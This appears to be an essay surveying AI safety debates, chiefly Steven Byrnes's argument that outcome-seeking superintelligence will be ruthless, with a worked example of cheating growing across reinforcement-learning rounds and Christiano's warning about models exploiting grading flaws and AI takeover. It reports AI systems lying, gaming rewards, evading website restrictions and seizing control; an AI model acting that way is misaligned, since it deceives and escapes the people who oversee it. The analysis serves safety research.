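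One reviewer complained that the post does not fully support its title, because training GPTs on a prediction task does not settle what the trained models are. The reviewer added that being human has no upper limit either, since a more intelligent person can always do better at human goals. Another critic accepted the conclusion but called the comparison that leads to it "locally invalid". In reply, Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, in which human ability is not enough to do the prediction task perfectly, so training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

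On that reading he is right, and the log loss doesn't limit the abilities a model may develop, but the model's behaviour can still be limited. A perfect predictor of a weak chess player would play that player's blunders even if it could calculate better moves. The extra ability would show only if someone changed the prompt, the sampling or the training. Cohen and Hutter's main argument is about behaviour, so it still holds as long as nobody makes such a change.

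### Why language models are not ruthless

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, is pessimistic about superintelligence but thinks imitation protects us for now. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefits it, with no concern for whether anyone lives or dies. Today's language models don't behave like this, which he attributes to their imitation of humans.

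Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice for how an AI could choose actions well enough to found and run companies for years, or invent new sciences. One is imitation of skilled people, which he considers the source of almost all of a language model's ability. Those people are mostly not ruthless, so the model isn't either. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. Such a search uses any means that works, so "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and an AI that wants people to be happy may drug them.

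Byrnes then argues that superintelligence will be ruthless whether or not it comes from language models. If language models keep getting their abilities from imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and some other kind of AI eventually will, by searching for outcomes. If someone finds a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, that will also require this kind of search. He expects the first scenario but thinks it hardly matters which one happens.

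Byrnes tests whether AIs could get far beyond human knowledge by imagining millions of them in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new information from outside. Humanity passed a similar test when it invented language, science and industry. To pass it, the AIs would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that if they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up until the system produced nonsense. In his view, they would have to select ideas by results, and over the centuries that selection would weaken whatever human decency they started with.

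The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty illustrates how such dilution might work. Suppose a model cheats in 1 per cent of tasks, and cheating earns 0.1 more reward than honest work. Each round of training starts from the previous round's model, and the penalty, weighted by β = 0.1, keeps the new model close to that one rather than to the original imitator. If each round fully optimizes the penalized reward, it multiplies the odds of cheating by e, or about 2.7. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model cheats, with and without extra training in good character that cancels some or all of the reward for cheating.

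| Rounds | No character training | Half the advantage cancelled | All of it cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 60% | 11% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 60% | 1% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 99.6% | 1% |

Character training that offsets only part of cheating's advantage just delays the result. If it more than offset that advantage, cheating would become rarer with each round. Keeping the model close to the original imitator in every round would also stop the drift, but it would limit how much the model could improve.

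One commenter proposed this kind of continuing character training and gave it an over 50 per cent chance of keeping AIs decent, but was less confident about superintelligence. The commenter added that people often judge new experiences by the values they already have, which can strengthen those values. Byrnes replied that learning without limit needs some objective measure of success, and that enough training on that measure would outweigh everything else. In the table's terms, they disagree about whether character training can keep detecting and cancelling every advantage of bad conduct as the AI gets better at finding new ones.

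Other commenters questioned whether imitation and a search for outcomes are the only two explanations for competence. People also learn from random surprises, for instance, which seems to be neither. Byrnes answered that conventional programming can also achieve impressive things, but that he knew of no other plausible route to superintelligence. His view is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out other routes.

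Humans are the hardest case for his argument, since they pursue outcomes well enough to build a civilization, yet most are not ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks developers could probably do something similar for AI, but that nobody yet knows how. His conclusion that capable search would be ruthless therefore assumes no such technical advance.

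### Can a model learn by imitation how to keep learning?

Byrnes separately argues that a language model can't imitate the process by which a person learns, at least not well enough to learn a subject that nobody has invented yet. It can imitate Joe today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but Byrnes says it can't imitate the process that changes Joe over that month.

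When a person or a program such as AlphaZero learns, the connections or parameters inside it change, and later learning builds on those changes. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Byrnes argues that a model trained on AlphaZero's improvement over millions of updates would therefore have to reproduce the effect of further updates using only its temporary internal activity. He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by finding the learning algorithm itself, but he doubts that any practical network could.

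He thinks notes don't solve the problem. Suppose intelligent adults from a century before linear algebra took turns trying to invent it, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. The subject's connected ideas take far longer than an hour to absorb, so nobody would ever get far enough to add to it. He expects a language model to have the same trouble with a new field that exists only in the text in front of it.

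Critics have answered that a model can write down an insight in a form it can quickly use later, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write better notes. The analogy may also be too strict, because a model reads its notes far faster than a person does. Another objection is that the limit comes from current networks rather than from imitation itself. On this view, humans invent new fields, so a model that can't is a poor imitation of them, and the models Byrnes describes fall short of the human ceiling.

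Cole Wyeth, a researcher who debated this with Byrnes at length, thinks imitation is the easiest route to a safe AI. He argues that any AI that serves a person's values has to both represent those values and care about them, and that making it care is surprisingly hard. A faithful model of the person does both, because running it produces the choices the person would make. Wyeth accepts that the model must stay faithful in new circumstances and over long periods, and that this is difficult.

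Wyeth suspects that modest changes, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning, may be enough for continual learning. If engineers had a good family of learning algorithms, imitation could find the one that learns as a particular human does. Byrnes asked why engineers would need anything further, since they could run a million fast copies of that human. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, and that nobody knows what a person would be like after so long. They did not settle the disagreement, and Wyeth's plan still depends on a learning method that nobody has shown to work and on a copy that keeps its values while it learns.

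### What the mathematics results of 2026 change

Byrnes published his prediction in February 2026, before AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and found the exponent of matrix multiplication. Both results count against a strong version of his first branch, in which language models stay close to what people have already worked out. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and proving it required going far beyond the training data.

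The proofs don't meet his sealed-box standard, though, which requires building new fields on other new fields without human help. People had posed both problems and built the fields they belong to, and a mathematician guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. A better test of his claim than the fame of the problems is whether the proofs introduced concepts that mathematicians will go on to use.

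The results fit Byrnes's second branch better, since the systems had training beyond imitation and a proof checker can give them objective feedback on what works. Byrnes has made this point about proof checkers himself, adding that human mathematicians made progress for centuries without them. But this kind of success is little evidence about ruthlessness. A system that stops at nothing to find a valid proof does no harm if all it can do is write proofs, and Byrnes is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips. The relevant evidence is how such models behave when they can act in other ways. Claude's evasion of restrictions on real websites shows some willingness to put the task before the rules, but it falls well short of the indifference to human life that Byrnes predicts.

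When asked what would change his mind, Byrnes described three kinds of AI that would confuse him if they weren't ruthless. He would definitely be confused if a company had trained the AI only with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, without pre-training. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning had made the AI's written reasoning unrecognizable in any language. He might be confused if the AI produced results that its pre-trained version had almost no chance of producing, such as one in 10^100, even with the best sampling methods.

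The Riemann proof looks like a candidate for the last of these, but its length alone doesn't qualify it. If a pre-trained model got each line right 99.99 per cent of the time, its chance of writing all 17 million lines without an error would be about one in 10^738. With a checker that rejected each bad line, the same model would need barely more than one attempt per line. Finding the proof's strategy is harder. Developers could learn more by giving the pre-trained model the same checker and the same amount of search, and seeing how far it got.

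### Christiano's warning about training on scores

Christiano once hoped to reach safe, highly capable AI by training systems to imitate people who had AI assistants. In November 2026, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

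This is a forecast by one well-informed person, and it concerns a different kind of training from the one Cohen and Hutter defend. They too contrast imitators with systems trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, which they consider seriously dangerous. They advise regulators to restrict those systems without placing the same burden on imitators. Since developers of leading models now routinely train their imitators further on scores, such a rule would have to stop exempting a model as soon as that training began.
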